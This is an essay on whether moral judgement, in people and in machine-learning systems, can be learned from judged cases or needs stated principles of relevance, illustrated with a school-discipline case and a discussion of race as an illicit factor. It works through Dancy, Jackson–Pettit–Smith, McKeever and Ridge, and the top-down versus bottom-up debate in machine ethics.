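# Learning moral judgement from cases or from principles about which factors matter

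## The question and the terms it uses

Moral judgement is the ability to decide whether something a person has done, or is about to do, is right or wrong and what response it deserves. People acquire it while growing up, and for some decades engineers have tried to build something like it into machines. Anyone teaching a person or a machine can use cases that somebody has already judged, and general statements about which features of a case matter and why. Philosophers and legal scholars have long disputed how much can be learned from the cases alone, and computer scientists now dispute it too. The question matters in practice largely because of prejudice, since past verdicts may have been influenced by a person's race or sex when they should not have been.

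A school, for example, has to punish a student who copied answers from her phone during a chemistry exam. She had cheated once before, two years earlier, and this time she admitted it as soon as the teacher asked. Her file also records that she is sixteen, that she is Black and that she plays the clarinet. Each of these facts is a *factor*, a feature of the case that might bear on the verdict. Playing the clarinet is irrelevant, and nobody is likely to think otherwise. Race is an *illicit factor* because it should not influence the verdict, though in many schools it has.

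The school can warn her, cancel her mark or suspend her. The decision falls to a deputy head who started on Monday and has never made one like it, so somebody has to teach him.

### Three ways to teach the deputy head

The school could hand him a binder of two hundred old cases, with only the facts and the penalty for each. These are *bare verdicts*. Or it could give him *reasoned verdicts*, in which whoever made the decision also names the factors that decided the case and explains why they did. For example, the school cancelled one boy's mark but did not suspend him, because he confessed before anyone had proof and because his earlier offence, at the age of eleven, was too long ago to count for much.

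Instead of the binder, the school could give him a single sheet of paper with these lines: an earlier offence counts towards a heavier penalty, owning up counts towards a lighter one, and a student's race does not count. Each line is a *principle of relevance*, a general statement that a factor counts for, counts against or does not count in a class of judgements.

The sheet is quick to learn, but the deputy head can't use it to decide how much the girl with the phone's reoffending should count against her, or how much her confession should count in her favour. The binder would help, since it shows what the school did with other students who reoffended and confessed. But if the school has for years suspended Black students for things that earned white students a warning, a deputy head who studies the binder well will learn that pattern too. Written reasons protect him only as far as they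 are honest and complete. Few people would write down that race had influenced them, and some would not know that it had.

### Three questions that people run together

The question of whether cases are enough contains at least three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. They are whether morality has a pattern that anyone could state, whether a learner can pick up that pattern from cases, and whether anyone needs stated principles to correct or check what the learner picked up.

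Most philosophers accept that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, so any act exactly like a wrong one, in a world exactly like ours, is also wrong. Morality must therefore have a pattern in a thin sense, but Väyrynen (2011), in *Moral Particularism*, explains why this does not amount to a principle. A full description of an act includes much that has nothing to do with its rightness, such as its having happened east of Hollywood, while a genuine principle includes only what is directly relevant. The dispute is about principles of this selective kind. Generalists hold that moral judgement depends on them and particularists hold that it does not, though some particularists, as Väyrynen notes, allow that morality may display patterns anyway.

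A learner may master a pattern without being able to put it into words. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), generalists compare this to grammar, which has rules even though people can simply hear that a sentence is ungrammatical. A pattern might also be too intricate for two hundred files to reveal. Learning may be possible even where there is no pattern. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, denies that good judges need principles but thinks they learn from experience. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he writes that similar cases show a judge what sort of thing to look out for and inform the next judgement without forcing it.

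Even if the deputy head's decisions come to match the old ones closely, somebody still has to check whether the old ones were any good, and consistency doesn't show that they were. Dancy gives the example of a person who tells the truth to friends and lies to strangers. If his principle is "don't lie to your friends", he is consistent. So is a deputy head who always suspends Black students and always warns white ones. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) make a related point about teaching "values" to machines. The word can mean what people happen to prefer or ethical principles that they could reasonably defend, and we learn about the two in different ways. The binder is direct evidence only of what the school preferred.

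### What a principle claims

"Don't break your promises" can mean two things. As an *absolute principle*, it means that breaking a promise is always wrong overall, whatever reasons there are for doing it. As a *contributory principle*, it means that breaking a promise always counts against an act, though other factors may outweigh it.

*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2024) illustrates the difference between absolute and contributory principles with a case. We hear that someone broke a promise, and we think the act wrong. Then we learn that breaking it was the only way to save a life, and we change our minds. When we later learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our original view. An absolute principle against breaking promises would have made the later facts irrelevant. On the contributory reading, the broken promise counts against the act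 throughout, but other facts can outweigh it. Contributory principles do not, however, tell the judge how to weigh these factors together. Engineers face the same choice when they treat ethics as a set of constraints on a program. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) distinguishes hard constraints, which a machine must never violate, from soft ones, which it may stretch in pursuit of other goals.

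On the deputy head's sheet, the lines about earlier offences and owning up are contributory. The line about race only excludes race from consideration. It fits neither description, because it gives race no weight in either direction and condemns no particular penalty.

Principles also do two jobs, which philosophers separate under the names *standard* and *guide*. A standard explains why an act is right or wrong. A guide helps someone decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an analogy from the stock market: "buy low and sell high" explains what success consists in and is nearly useless to an investor on a Tuesday morning, who would do better with "have a diversified portfolio". For the school, the standard might be that a penalty should be in proportion to the wrong, and the guide might be to look up earlier offences and hear the student out before deciding anything.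 A guide need not work like a recipe. Väyrynen's test is whether conscientious people act well more reliably with it than without it, and he accepts that they will still need judgement to apply it. (He repeats H. L. A. Hart's puzzle about whether a war memorial in the form of a Jeep breaks the rule "No vehicles in the park".)

The principle "race does not count" can serve as both a standard for the penalty and a guide for the person setting it. As a standard, it means that the student's race must make no difference to the penalty. The obvious guide is never to look at the line of the file that records race. A deputy head could follow this guide and still fall short of the standard if he infers the student's race from her name or street and it affects the penalty he gives.

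### How a machine learns from judged cases

A machine can be taught moral judgement from cases labelled only with verdicts, without the reasons for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes most current systems as relying on deep learning, in which a model learns a task from examples rather than from hand-written instructions. The model is a *neural network*, made of connected layers of simple processing units called neurons. Each connection has a numerical strength, or *weight*. An example enters the first layer as numbers, each later layer transforms what it receives from the one before, and the last layer produces an answer. When the answer is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to bring it closer to the right one.

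A network with a single neuron is small enough to follow by hand. In this example it takes three inputs, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether the student had offended before, whether she owned up, and whether she is Black. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results to get a score *s*, and converts the score into a probability of suspension, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). If all the weights start at zero, *p* is 0.5 for every student.

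The network now receives the file of a Black student who had offended before and did not own up. The school suspended the student, so the right answer, or *label*, is 1. The network's answer was 0.5, so the error is 0.5. A standard rule changes each weight by a small step (say 0.1) times the error times the input. The weights on an earlier offence and on being Black therefore each go up by 0.05. The weight on owning up stays at zero because that input was 0.

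The algorithm can't separate the effect of earlier offences from the effect of race using that one file, but it can with others. The file of a white repeat offender whom the school suspended would raise the weight on earlier offences and leave the weight on race unchanged. The file of a Black first offender who received only a warning would bring the weight on race back down. But if the school really did punish Black students more heavily for the same conduct, the weight on race will settle above zero, because the algorithm only reduces error and that weight makes its predictions more accurate. Large networks learn the same way with billions of weights, and nobody can go through them and find the one for race.

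In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) sketch how researchers might do this with real moral opinions. Perhaps a thousand people would describe moral problems in their own words and mark the option they think is wrong. Each would then judge perhaps a hundred problems written by others. The network would train on 90 per cent of the problems. The researchers would test it on the other 10 per cent, revise it, and test it again on new problems. A high score would show that the network can predict these people's verdicts. If they share a prejudice, it will affect their verdicts on the training and test problems alike, so it will not lower the score.

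Language models, the networks behind chatbots, go through more than one round of training. In *pretraining*, developers train the model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, and the actual next word is the label. In *fine-tuning*, developers train the model further on a smaller set of examples they choose, such as ten thousand school cases with their penalties. Pretraining complicates any experiment on what cases alone can teach, because the text is full of sermons, court judgments, advice columns and school rules. The model's weights therefore already reflect many reasons and principles before anyone fine-tunes it on verdicts given without reasons.

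How to train on a written principle is less obvious, because the algorithm needs examples with right answers, and "race does not count" is not one. Developers can write documents that state the principle, explain it and describe people applying it, and then train the model to predict that text. Or they can have a model draft answers to many cases, have a model correct or grade each draft against the principle, and train on the best answers. Both methods train the model on examples produced using the principle. Some AI companies write long statements of how their models should behave, known as *model specifications* or *constitutions*, and use them in training. A developer can also put the principle in the instructions given to the model when it is used. The model may then follow the principle for that conversation, but its weights don't change.

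### Bottom-up, top-down and mixtures

Machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots, calls the two broad strategies "top-down" and "bottom-up". Allen, Smit and Wallach put both terms, along with "hybrid", in the subtitle of *Artificial Morality* in 2005. Wallach and Allen divided up the research the same way in a later book, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Machines*. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, defines a top-down system as one in which a comprehensive ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or the golden rule, controls how the machine evaluates an action. A bottom-up system, in his definition, develops its moral competence by learning, by something like a child's development, or by simulated evolution. Delphi, a language model that researchers trained on people's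 verdicts about everyday situations, is a well-known bottom-up example.

The labels "bottom-up" and "top-down" only roughly fit the school's three kinds of material. Bare verdicts are bottom-up and the sheet of principles is top-down, but reasoned verdicts don't clearly fit either label. A language model trained on a constitution is even harder to classify, because its material is top-down but its method of learning is bottom-up.

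Each strategy has problems that push engineers towards the other. Allen and colleagues point out that philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions, or none. The consequences of an act also continue without limit, so no computer could finish calculating them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg add that concepts like justice and autonomy are too vague to program, and that somebody has to choose the starting principles, on which moral theorists disagree. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* still argues for starting from principles, because people can better predict what such a machine will do and can examine how it reached a decision.

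Bottom-up systems are weak on that second point. A network trained on verdicts may predict which acts people will call wrong without giving any reason that a patient or a defendant would recognise as one. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg explain that it also needs a vast amount of data because, with no prior list of relevant factors, it must treat even the difference between "a" and "the" as possibly relevant. Allen and colleagues note that bringing up children does not reliably produce moral adults, and they see no guarantee that training machines would go better.

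Wallach concluded that no single strategy was likely to be enough. He gave the example of a small network that the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained to classify actions such as "Jack kills Jill; many innocents are saved" as acceptable or unacceptable. The results were mixed, and Wallach took them to suggest that such a network would need top-down principles both to be accurate and to give any reasons for its answers.

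Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose a mixture of this kind for deciding which patient should receive a donated kidney. They first use surveys and experiments to list the features that people regard as morally relevant, and then apply machine learning. Some choices are easy, since hospitals already consider age and time on the waiting list, and it seems unfair to consider race, gender or religion. People disagree about other features, such as a history of violent crime or alcohol abuse. Somebody therefore has to decide what goes on the list before the network trains on any verdicts.

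## Arguments over whether moral judgement needs principles

On the deputy head's sheet of principles, an earlier offence always counts towards a heavier penalty, and owning up always counts towards a lighter one. W. D. Ross gave this kind of assumption its classic form in 1930. He listed a few features, such as keeping a promise or showing gratitude, that he thought always count in favour of an act, but he thought nobody could write a formula for weighing them when they conflict. He therefore accepted contributory principles but not absolute ones. Jonathan Dancy wants to do without both. In *Reasons and Moral Principles*, Väyrynen describes how particularists have shifted from arguing that there are no true moral principles towards claiming that morality does not depend on whether there are any. Dancy's official position is a version of the later claim.

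### Reasons that change from case to case

Dancy's argument starts from *holism about reasons*, the claim that a factor which is a reason in one case may be no reason, or an opposite reason, in another. His first example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is not about morality. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know that a drug has swapped red and blue in your vision, the same appearance is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Dancy means that the appearance is no longer any evidence for red, not that stronger evidence outweighs it.

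Jonathan Dancy thinks that reasons for action also depend on context. The fact that something is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it may be a reason to do it for someone protesting against a law that interferes in private life. *Jonathan Dancy's particularism* retells two more of his examples. A borrower should normally return what he borrowed, but not to a man who turns out to have stolen it. Telling the truth is normally good, but not to a Gestapo agent who wants to know the time. Even a promise may not give someone the usual reason to keep it. Dancy imagines someone who has promised not to keep her next three promises, and he leaves the reader to work out what reason the next one gives her. Nobody can say with confidence which of our reasons are the moral ones, so he thinks it would be strange if only those worked the same way in every case.

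Holism is a claim about how a factor could count, so a holist can accept that some factor has counted the same way every time so far, provided that it could have counted differently. Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever, two generalists, make this point in the longer Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the dispute.

They use a funny remark to explain the vocabulary Dancy built around holism. The remark's humour is a reason to make it. An audience that will appreciate it is an *enabler*, which is not itself a reason to make the remark, but without which the humour would not be a reason either. If the remark is also offensive, its offensiveness may be a *defeater*, which removes the reason instead of outweighing it. A gloomy mood that needs lifting is an *intensifier*, because it makes the humour a stronger reason than usual, and an *attenuator* makes a reason weaker. At the school, the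 girl's confession would be the reason for leniency, and the fact that she gave it freely would be an enabler.

Dancy needs the distinction between reasons and enablers to answer an obvious generalist reply to his examples. If a promise made under duress gives no reason to keep it, generalists can say that the real reason to keep a promise is "I promised and nobody forced me", not just "I promised". They can add another clause to deal with promises to do something immoral. Dancy replies that the expanded condition is no longer a reason. If I promised to meet you for lunch, my promise counts in favour of meeting you, but the fact that nobody forced me to make it does not. The longer condition guarantees that there is a reason, but only part of the condition is that reason.

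Joseph Raz, Roger Crisp and others hold that the reason, properly described, is the long condition. Ridge and McKeever record the worry that the larger a reason grows, the less often it recurs. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn from cases, because a learner can apply to new cases only what recurs.

Crisp has another defence, which appeals to the virtues. He says that lying may count differently in different cases, but that an act's honesty or generosity always counts in its favour. Dancy replies that it would be considerate to wipe the sweat from a torturer's brow while he works, but that nobody has any reason to do it.

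### Why holism does not refute principles

Suppose the school decides that an earlier offence counts towards a heavier penalty if the student was at least twelve at the time, but not otherwise. Earlier offences then matter in some files and not in others, as Dancy says reasons do, but a one-line principle covers every file.

Väyrynen, and McKeever and Ridge, made this reply around 2005. Schroeder (2007), in *a matter of principle*, a review of books by both sides, gives the simplest version. For any factor, the possible cases divide into those where it is a reason for an act, those where it is a reason against and those where it is no reason at all. If the factor's role varies between cases, holism is true of it. But a description of which cases fall into which group is still an exceptionless generalisation, and may be a simple one. Immanuel Kant, who believed in moral principles, arguably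 thought about happiness in this way. The fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour if the happiness and the means to it are consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing.

Dancy has conceded that holism does not make moral principles impossible, and Schroeder quotes his admission that he had on occasion "been rash enough" to claim that it does. Dancy now says that if holism is true, any true principles would be "cosmic accidents", and that moral philosophy could hardly have spent its history looking for accidents. McKeever and Ridge reply that whether the principles would be accidents depends on what goodness is. If being good simply is being a pleasure without malice in it, then it is no accident that pleasure counts only when it is free of malice.

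Their reply is conditional, and holism does not settle whether anyone can describe how the cases sort in fewer words than it would take to list them. But the reply does establish that no number of Dancy's examples can show that nobody can. In *Turning on Default Reasons* (2007), McKeever and Ridge call the argument from holism "unsound or question-begging" and instead object that a holist without principles must allow an enormous range of things to be possible reasons.

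Some philosophers accept holism and think that principles explain it. Piller (2006), in *Particularism and the structure of reasons*, calls holism true but uninteresting. On his account, principles govern a weaker relation than being a reason, and a factor can stand in that relation to an act without being a reason for it. Schroeder suspects that Dancy's real target was the idea that nothing could be a reason unless some features were reasons in their own right, whatever the circumstances, and that he was never attacking generalisations. A person can drop that idea and keep a general theory. For example, some believers hold that every wrong act is wrong because God forbids it. They explain all wrong acts in the same way, but on their view no act is wrong in itself, not even disobeying God.

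Schroeder also points to the logician John Horty, who models reasons as *defaults*, assumptions that stand until something defeats them. Horty can derive enablers, defeaters, intensifiers and attenuators from general rules for when one default defeats another. Dancy had offered this variety as evidence that rules could capture little.

### How a particularist thinks people learn

John McDowell explains how experienced people could make moral judgements without relying on principles by comparing moral knowledge to perception. On his view, upbringing and practice train a person's sensibilities until she can just see that a remark was cruel or that a friend wants company. He describes the person who knows what to do as "one who sees situations in a certain distinctive way".

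In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ridge and McKeever raise two difficulties for comparing moral judgement to perception. The first is that people often judge acts that nobody has done yet. The deputy head has to know that suspending the girl would be unfair before he suspends her, when there is nothing to see. The second is that an act is always wrong because of something else about it, so a person who properly sees that it is wrong must also grasp what makes it wrong. Generalists take that link between feature and verdict to be the beginnings of a principle. Dancy says that grasping the link is knowing what is a reason for what in this case only.

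Dancy once described the good judge as having a "contentless ability" to discern what matters when it matters, which does little to explain how someone could acquire that ability. He gives more detail in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, where he suggests that an experienced judge knows a range of ways in which a feature can contribute to a decision, and that these ways need have no common core. He compares this to knowing the word "and". Someone who had learned only that "and" joins two statements would be baffled by "two and two make four", "John and Mary lifted the boulder", and "And what do you think you are doing?" Competent speakers understand all of these without comparing each one with a central use. Similarly, a person who understands cruelty knows what kinds of difference it can make, and can recognise a kind she has not met before.

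If that is right, a teacher should look for variety in the cases. A binder of two hundred students who copied from their phones would show the deputy head only one thing that copying can do. Dancy does not explain how the learner gets from the contributions she has met to one that she hasn't. Smith (2006) noticed that particularism's opponents and qualified defenders give questions about moral knowledge more explicit attention than its outright defenders do.

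In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy responded to the objection that people acquire moral concepts from instances, which must resemble one another in ways that only a generalist can accept. He argued that the conclusion does not follow and suggested that artificial neural networks might help explain how someone could learn right from wrong without rules.

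The single-neuron network that predicted suspensions would not serve his purpose. It gives each factor one weight, so a confession shifts the score by the same amount in every file. This resembles Ross's theory, but with the weighing formula that Ross thought nobody could write. With a layer of neurons between the inputs and the output, the effect of a confession can vary from file to file.

Suppose a network scores remarks on three inputs, coded 1 or 0 as before: whether the remark is funny, whether the audience is receptive and whether the remark is cruel. The inputs feed two neurons, each of which switches on if its total is above 1.5. Neuron A computes *funny* + *receptive* − *cruel*, and neuron B computes *funny* + *cruel*. The output gains a point if A is on and loses a point if B is on. Being funny now adds a point to a kind remark's score if the audience is receptive and makes no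 difference if the audience is bored. It subtracts a point from a cruel remark's score whatever the audience, perhaps because people repeat a funny insult. The same feature can therefore count in favour of a remark, count against it or make no difference, as Dancy says it should. Networks with smoother versions of these neurons can learn such weights from judged examples, without anyone writing down a rule about jokes.

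*Rules*, an essay on moral knowledge and neuroscience, argues that if a living creature stored its moral knowledge as a great many rules, it would be physically impossible for it to find and apply the relevant ones in time to act.

Networks support Dancy's claim that someone can learn to handle variable reasons without consulting rules, but they do not show that there are no rules to state. The little network for jokes is a formula, and the description of it above could serve as a principle about humour. A network with billions of weights is also a formula, though nobody could read it. Whether that counts as a principle depends partly on how long a principle may be. Marcello Guarini, who trained the small network on examples like "Jack kills Jill", doubts in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* that such models fit Dancy's view. He uses the idea of a *surveyable* standard, one of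 limited length and complexity.

### The argument that there must be a pattern

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* that particularism must be false because people are able to learn moral words. Their argument is roughly as follows.

1. Moral differences require non-moral ones, as most philosophers accept. So for any right act, together with the world it occurs in, there is a complete non-moral description, *N*₁, such that every act that fits it is right.
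2. Other right acts fit other descriptions. An act is right, then, if it fits *N*₁ or *N*₂ or *N*₃, and so on, perhaps without end.
3. Nobody learns the word "right" by going through that list. Each of us met a finite number of examples and then went on to apply the word correctly to new acts.
4. If the descriptions on the list had nothing in common, our ability to go on would be a mystery. They must share a pattern, and learners must have latched on to it, even if it is enormously complex and they cannot say what it is.
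5. A statement that acts with this pattern are right would be a moral principle.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue against *shapelessness*, the view that the acts to which a moral word correctly applies have nothing in common that anyone could describe in non-moral terms. Philosophers call a common pattern that could be described in those terms a *shape*.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith also appeal to the way people argue. They consider it a platitude that a word applies to a thing because of what the thing is like. Someone who defends abortion has to say how infanticide is different, and someone who opposes contraception as unnatural has to explain why he does not object to glasses. If right acts shared no pattern, these demands would make no sense, and neither would a parent's demand to know why the school suspended her daughter but let another girl off with a warning.

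### What the replies leave standing

Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, gathers the particularist replies. They begin with Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that games have nothing in common except being games. A first and second game may both use a ball, the second and third may both have teams, and the third and fourth may both keep score, yet all four share no single feature. The same may be true of right acts. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that all four games share the feature of having a ball or teams or a score. Tsu accepts that this is less trivial than saying that each is one of the four, but wants evidence that a real list of this kind exists for games, let alone for right acts.

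Jay Garfield objects that any pattern we latch on to would have to be short and clear enough for a limited mind to learn, and that nobody has produced such a pattern for games. Tsu adds that Jackson, Pettit and Smith need to explain how anyone latches on to a pattern too complex to state. This objection is much weaker now, because neural networks learn from examples to pick up regularities that none of their designers could write down, and the gradual adjustment of weights explains how. Dancy brought in networks to support particularism, but they supply the explanation that the case for a pattern most lacked.

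Dancy has also appealed to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin as one. She concluded that for most concepts we learn the properties of typical examples, and that the examples need not all have any property in common. If "right" works like "bird", then step 4 assumes too much, because a learner could go on to new cases without having found anything that all the cases share. But resemblance to a typical case is itself a kind of pattern. It consists of some typical properties and a sense of how many are enough, and one could easily write out a rough version for birds.

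Tsu uses Horty's defaults to argue for the other side. If we are told that Tweety is a bird, we infer that Tweety flies, but we withdraw the inference when told that Tweety is a penguin. Tsu argues that competence with "bird" therefore consists in knowing such defaults and what defeats them, and doesn't require a feature shared by all birds. Schroeder uses the same logic to show how general rules could govern reasons that vary from case to case. The two uses are compatible, because some features could defeat others in a regular way even if all right acts had no single feature in common, and a learner would need only that regularity.

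McDowell's reply is harder to answer. He says that however many kind or cruel acts we list, there *may* be no way to group just those acts in non-moral terms. Our response to them could be what unites them, and we respond alike because we share what Wittgenstein called a form of life, which includes our sense of what is outrageous, what is funny and which things are similar. Tsu gives the example of a grown man in colourful costume who dances for his aged parents. A Chinese onlooker sees filial piety, but a foreigner might watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common and still not know why anyone calls them pious.

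The underlying puzzle about following rules is that any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. Philosophers illustrate it with the invented word "grue", which applies to things that look green if examined up to today and to things that look blue if examined later. Every green thing seen so far is an equally good example of grue. We keep using "green" because we already found green things alike before we saw the examples. A deputy head who grew up with schools and exams sees at once that answers on a phone are like answers inked on a sleeve. A machine starts with only the sense of similarity that its design and earlier training have given it.

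The puzzle about rules shows that learning from examples takes the right sort of learner, but it does not show that right acts are shapeless. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, distinguishes two claims that people might have in mind when they speak of shapelessness. The weaker claim is that no non-moral pattern is part of the *meaning* of a moral word, so nobody could discover one by reflecting on the word. The stronger claim is that there is no such pattern at all, even for someone who knew every right act and could study the collection indefinitely. Only the stronger claim contradicts Jackson, Pettit and Smith, and Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it in the literature. McDowell said he was merely removing a prejudice against it. The puzzle supports the weaker claim at most, since a pattern too complicated for anyone to express would still be a pattern.

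Väyrynen adds that shapelessness, if it is real, may not be specific to morality. "Pain" and "belief" may have no shape in physical terms either, and philosophers of mind have not had to change their theories because of that.

Tsu also uses jade to argue against the platitude about words. People apply the word "jade" to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemistry. One could say that all jade shares the feature of being jadeite or nephrite, but Tsu considers this too trivial to interest anyone who wants to codify morality. A philosopher who wants to know *why* acts are right may well agree, but a list of the two minerals would be enough for someone learning to sort stones.

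Tsu claims only a limited victory, which seems fair. McDowell needs it to be possible for right acts to have no shape, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith have not shown that this is impossible, as their argument requires. But each reply that explains how people learn, whether from typical cases, defaults or shared responses, identifies some regularity they can learn from. With shared responses, the regularity lies partly in the community, but a newcomer still has to learn it.

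### Whether a wise judge needs a finite list

McKeever and Ridge give a different argument for principles. They accept holism and ask what would explain reliable moral judgement. People often reach justified verdicts from very short descriptions. When we hear that a student copied her answers, we conclude that she did wrong, though we have not ruled out that the teacher told her to copy them. McKeever and Ridge argue that this conclusion would be unjustified unless there were at least true hedged principles, such as that copying is wrong other things being equal.

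They then consider a person of practical wisdom, who can judge correctly in any kind of new situation as long as she has the facts. They argue that she can do this only if the features that could be reasons and the conditions that could defeat them are limited in number, because otherwise she would never finish checking. *Explaining Moral Knowledge* (2014) quotes their conclusion that she has internalised "a finite and manageable set of non-hedged moral principles" that together codify all of morality.

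Schroeder finds neither stage convincing. People often draw general conclusions from limited evidence. Someone who has seen a hundred swans, all white, may reasonably conclude that all swans are white, and her inference does not seem to depend on a true principle connecting those hundred to the rest. Schroeder sees no reason why moral inferences should be different.

He objects to the second stage, arguing that a person can believe in moral knowledge without believing that anyone could judge correctly in *any* completely new circumstances. He concedes that McKeever and Ridge do better when they discuss how we engage with fiction. He also notes that they treat evidence quite differently from moral reasons. They allow that anything can be evidence for anything, and that just about anything can undermine it, yet people still come to know things, as a detective can without a finite list of the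 facts that might bear on who committed the crime.

The detective example seems to me to be weak support for a finite checklist, because she does her job without one. Real people are also much less reliable moral judges than the wise person in the argument. Ridge and McKeever report in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that some philosophers regard moral wisdom as a skill that applies widely but can fail in completely new circumstances. Every learner we know of fits that description, and such a learner needs regularity only in the part of the world she works in.

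Some philosophers hold positions in between. Richard Holton reads "lying is wrong" as "if an act is a lie, and *that's it*, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other principle overrides this one on the facts at hand. Mark Lance and Margaret Little say that lying is wrong under normal conditions, and that a game in which bluffing is part of the fun is not normal. A teacher could tell a child either of these, but the child would still have to learn from somewhere else how to recognise when another principle overrides this one, or when conditions are not normal.

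### Whether particularists can still speak of reasons

In *Particular Reasons*, Berker (2007) argues that Dancy's position undermines the notion it starts from. Particularists, like most of their opponents, picture morality on three levels. The bottom level consists of the non-moral facts about an act, for example that it would keep a promise. These facts give rise to reasons for and against the act, each with some weight. The balance of reasons makes the act right or wrong.

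A simple utilitarian can spell out both the step from facts to reasons and the step from reasons to a verdict. Pleasure always gives a reason for an act and pain a reason against it, in proportion to their amounts. If an act would bring one person five units of pleasure and another two units of pain, its score is 5 − 2 = 3, and the right act is the one with the highest score. Ross can spell out only the first step. He holds that keeping a promise always gives a reason in favour of an act, but that no formula takes us from the reasons to the verdict. Dancy and his allies say that no finite formula captures either step.

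Berker asks what particularists can mean by calling something a reason. A reason is usually said to "count in favour" of an act. A utilitarian can explain the phrase, because a reason adds to the total. Ross can at least say that the same feature would count the same way elsewhere. But if whether a feature counts for or against an act may change from case to case in ways that nobody could finitely describe, and if there is no describable way in which reasons combine, then "counts in favour" is an empty metaphor. Particularists could avoid this by allowing that reasons combine according to some finite function, but Berker argues that they would then be committed to a number of exceptionless principles. He suggests that they might do better to stop describing morality in terms of reasons. Lechler, in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, responds to the challenge,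 which she understands as a complaint that particularists cannot show that reasons always contribute to the overall verdict.

The dispute matters for teaching because it affects what people can learn from verdicts that come with reasons. Dancy takes "that's stealing, so it's wrong" to state what makes this particular act wrong, without relying on a hidden principle about stealing. Suppose a school writes that it spared a boy suspension because he confessed early, and the deputy head reads this when deciding a girl's case. On Dancy's view, the deputy head learns what mattered in the boy's case and that it might well matter in the girl's. But the boy's case can suggest this only if confessions matter with some regularity. If they counted for leniency in one case, against it in the next and not at all in a third, at random, his file would give the deputy head no reason to look for a confession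 in hers. A particularist who wants people to learn from reasons therefore needs reasons to be fairly stable, even if no principle specifies exactly how stable.

### What this means for a learner

The case for generalism gives surprisingly little support to the sheet of principles. Jackson, Pettit and Smith infer that there is a pattern from the fact that people pick it up from examples and apply it to new cases. If they are right, learners grasp the pattern before anyone has stated it, and perhaps without anyone ever stating it. McKeever and Ridge credit their wise judge with at least an implicit grasp of principles, and compare this to a good reasoner's grasp of the rule that from "if *p* then *q*" and "*p*" one may conclude "*q*". Most good reasoners have never seen the rule written down and do not use it as an extra premise. Schroeder remarks that McKeever and Ridge never defend the view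 that moral knowledge begins with general principles and works down to instances.

These arguments don't show that bare verdicts are enough to teach moral judgement. People who judge competently were also given explanations as they grew up, such as that hitting is wrong because it hurts, or that a promise is a promise. Their competence doesn't show how much they learned from the examples and how much from the explanations that came with them. Particularism also allows a teacher to use principles. Dancy calls them crutches at best, but a novice may need a crutch. A generalist could teach the deputy head entirely from the binder of cases, and a particularist could start him with the sheet of principles and hope that he soon stops looking at it.

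## Whether a judge without principles can rule out race

One principle on the deputy head's sheet is that a student's race does not count. A particularist thinks a good judge doesn't need this principle, because he will see what matters in each case. But the best-known particularists also think that almost anything might matter in some case. Margaret Little writes that any feature may become morally significant, "from shoelace colour to the day of the week", and Dancy writes that there is no limit to the number of properties that can sometimes be important. A judge who believes them seems to have no grounds for ruling out race before he looks at the case.

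### The flattening objection

Mark Lance and Little saw the problem themselves, as quoted in *Turning on Default Reasons*. If reasons vary with context, as holists say, then lying, killing and causing pain seem to have no closer connection to wrongness than telling the truth, healing and giving pleasure. Yet a morally wise person surely knows that pain is deeply different from shoelace colour. McKeever and Ridge made this worry into an objection, accusing particularists of flattening the moral landscape.

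Philosophers use shoelaces in this argument because nobody cares about them. No teacher is tempted to suspend a student for wearing red laces, so lacking a principle against it does no harm. But plenty of teachers have punished students more severely for being Black.

Utilitarians and Kantians can agree that shoelace colour sometimes matters. Red laces might start a fight, or somebody might have promised to wear blue ones. Hicks (2014), in *Particularism Doesn’t Flatten*, calls this indirect relevance, because the colour matters only by affecting something else. In her example, Pat assaults a stranger in mistaken self-defence, partly because the stranger has a neo-Nazi tattoo. The pain Pat causes is directly relevant to whether she did wrong, but the tattoo matters only through things like the fear it caused. The flattening objection is that particularists must allow that shoelace colour,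 and presumably race, could matter directly. McKeever and Ridge complain that particularists have never produced a case in which shoelace colour does.

Hicks replies that particularists need not accept that race could matter in this way. On her minimal version of particularism, there are no true moral principles because any true one would have to be infinitely long. An infinite list can still leave things out, as the list of even numbers leaves out seven. Holism is about features that are reasons in some cases, and it does not imply that every feature can be a reason. A particularist can therefore consistently say that race never directly affects what a student deserves.

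But Hicks also points out that "shoelace colour never makes a moral difference" would itself be a general moral truth, and that some particularists might not want to accept even that. Likewise, a particularist who rules out race in advance has accepted a principle of relevance, although a negative one. Alan Thomas, another particularist whom Hicks quotes, instead says that the moral landscape really is flat. Anyone who agrees with him has to work out afresh in each case why race is no ground for punishment.

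### Default reasons

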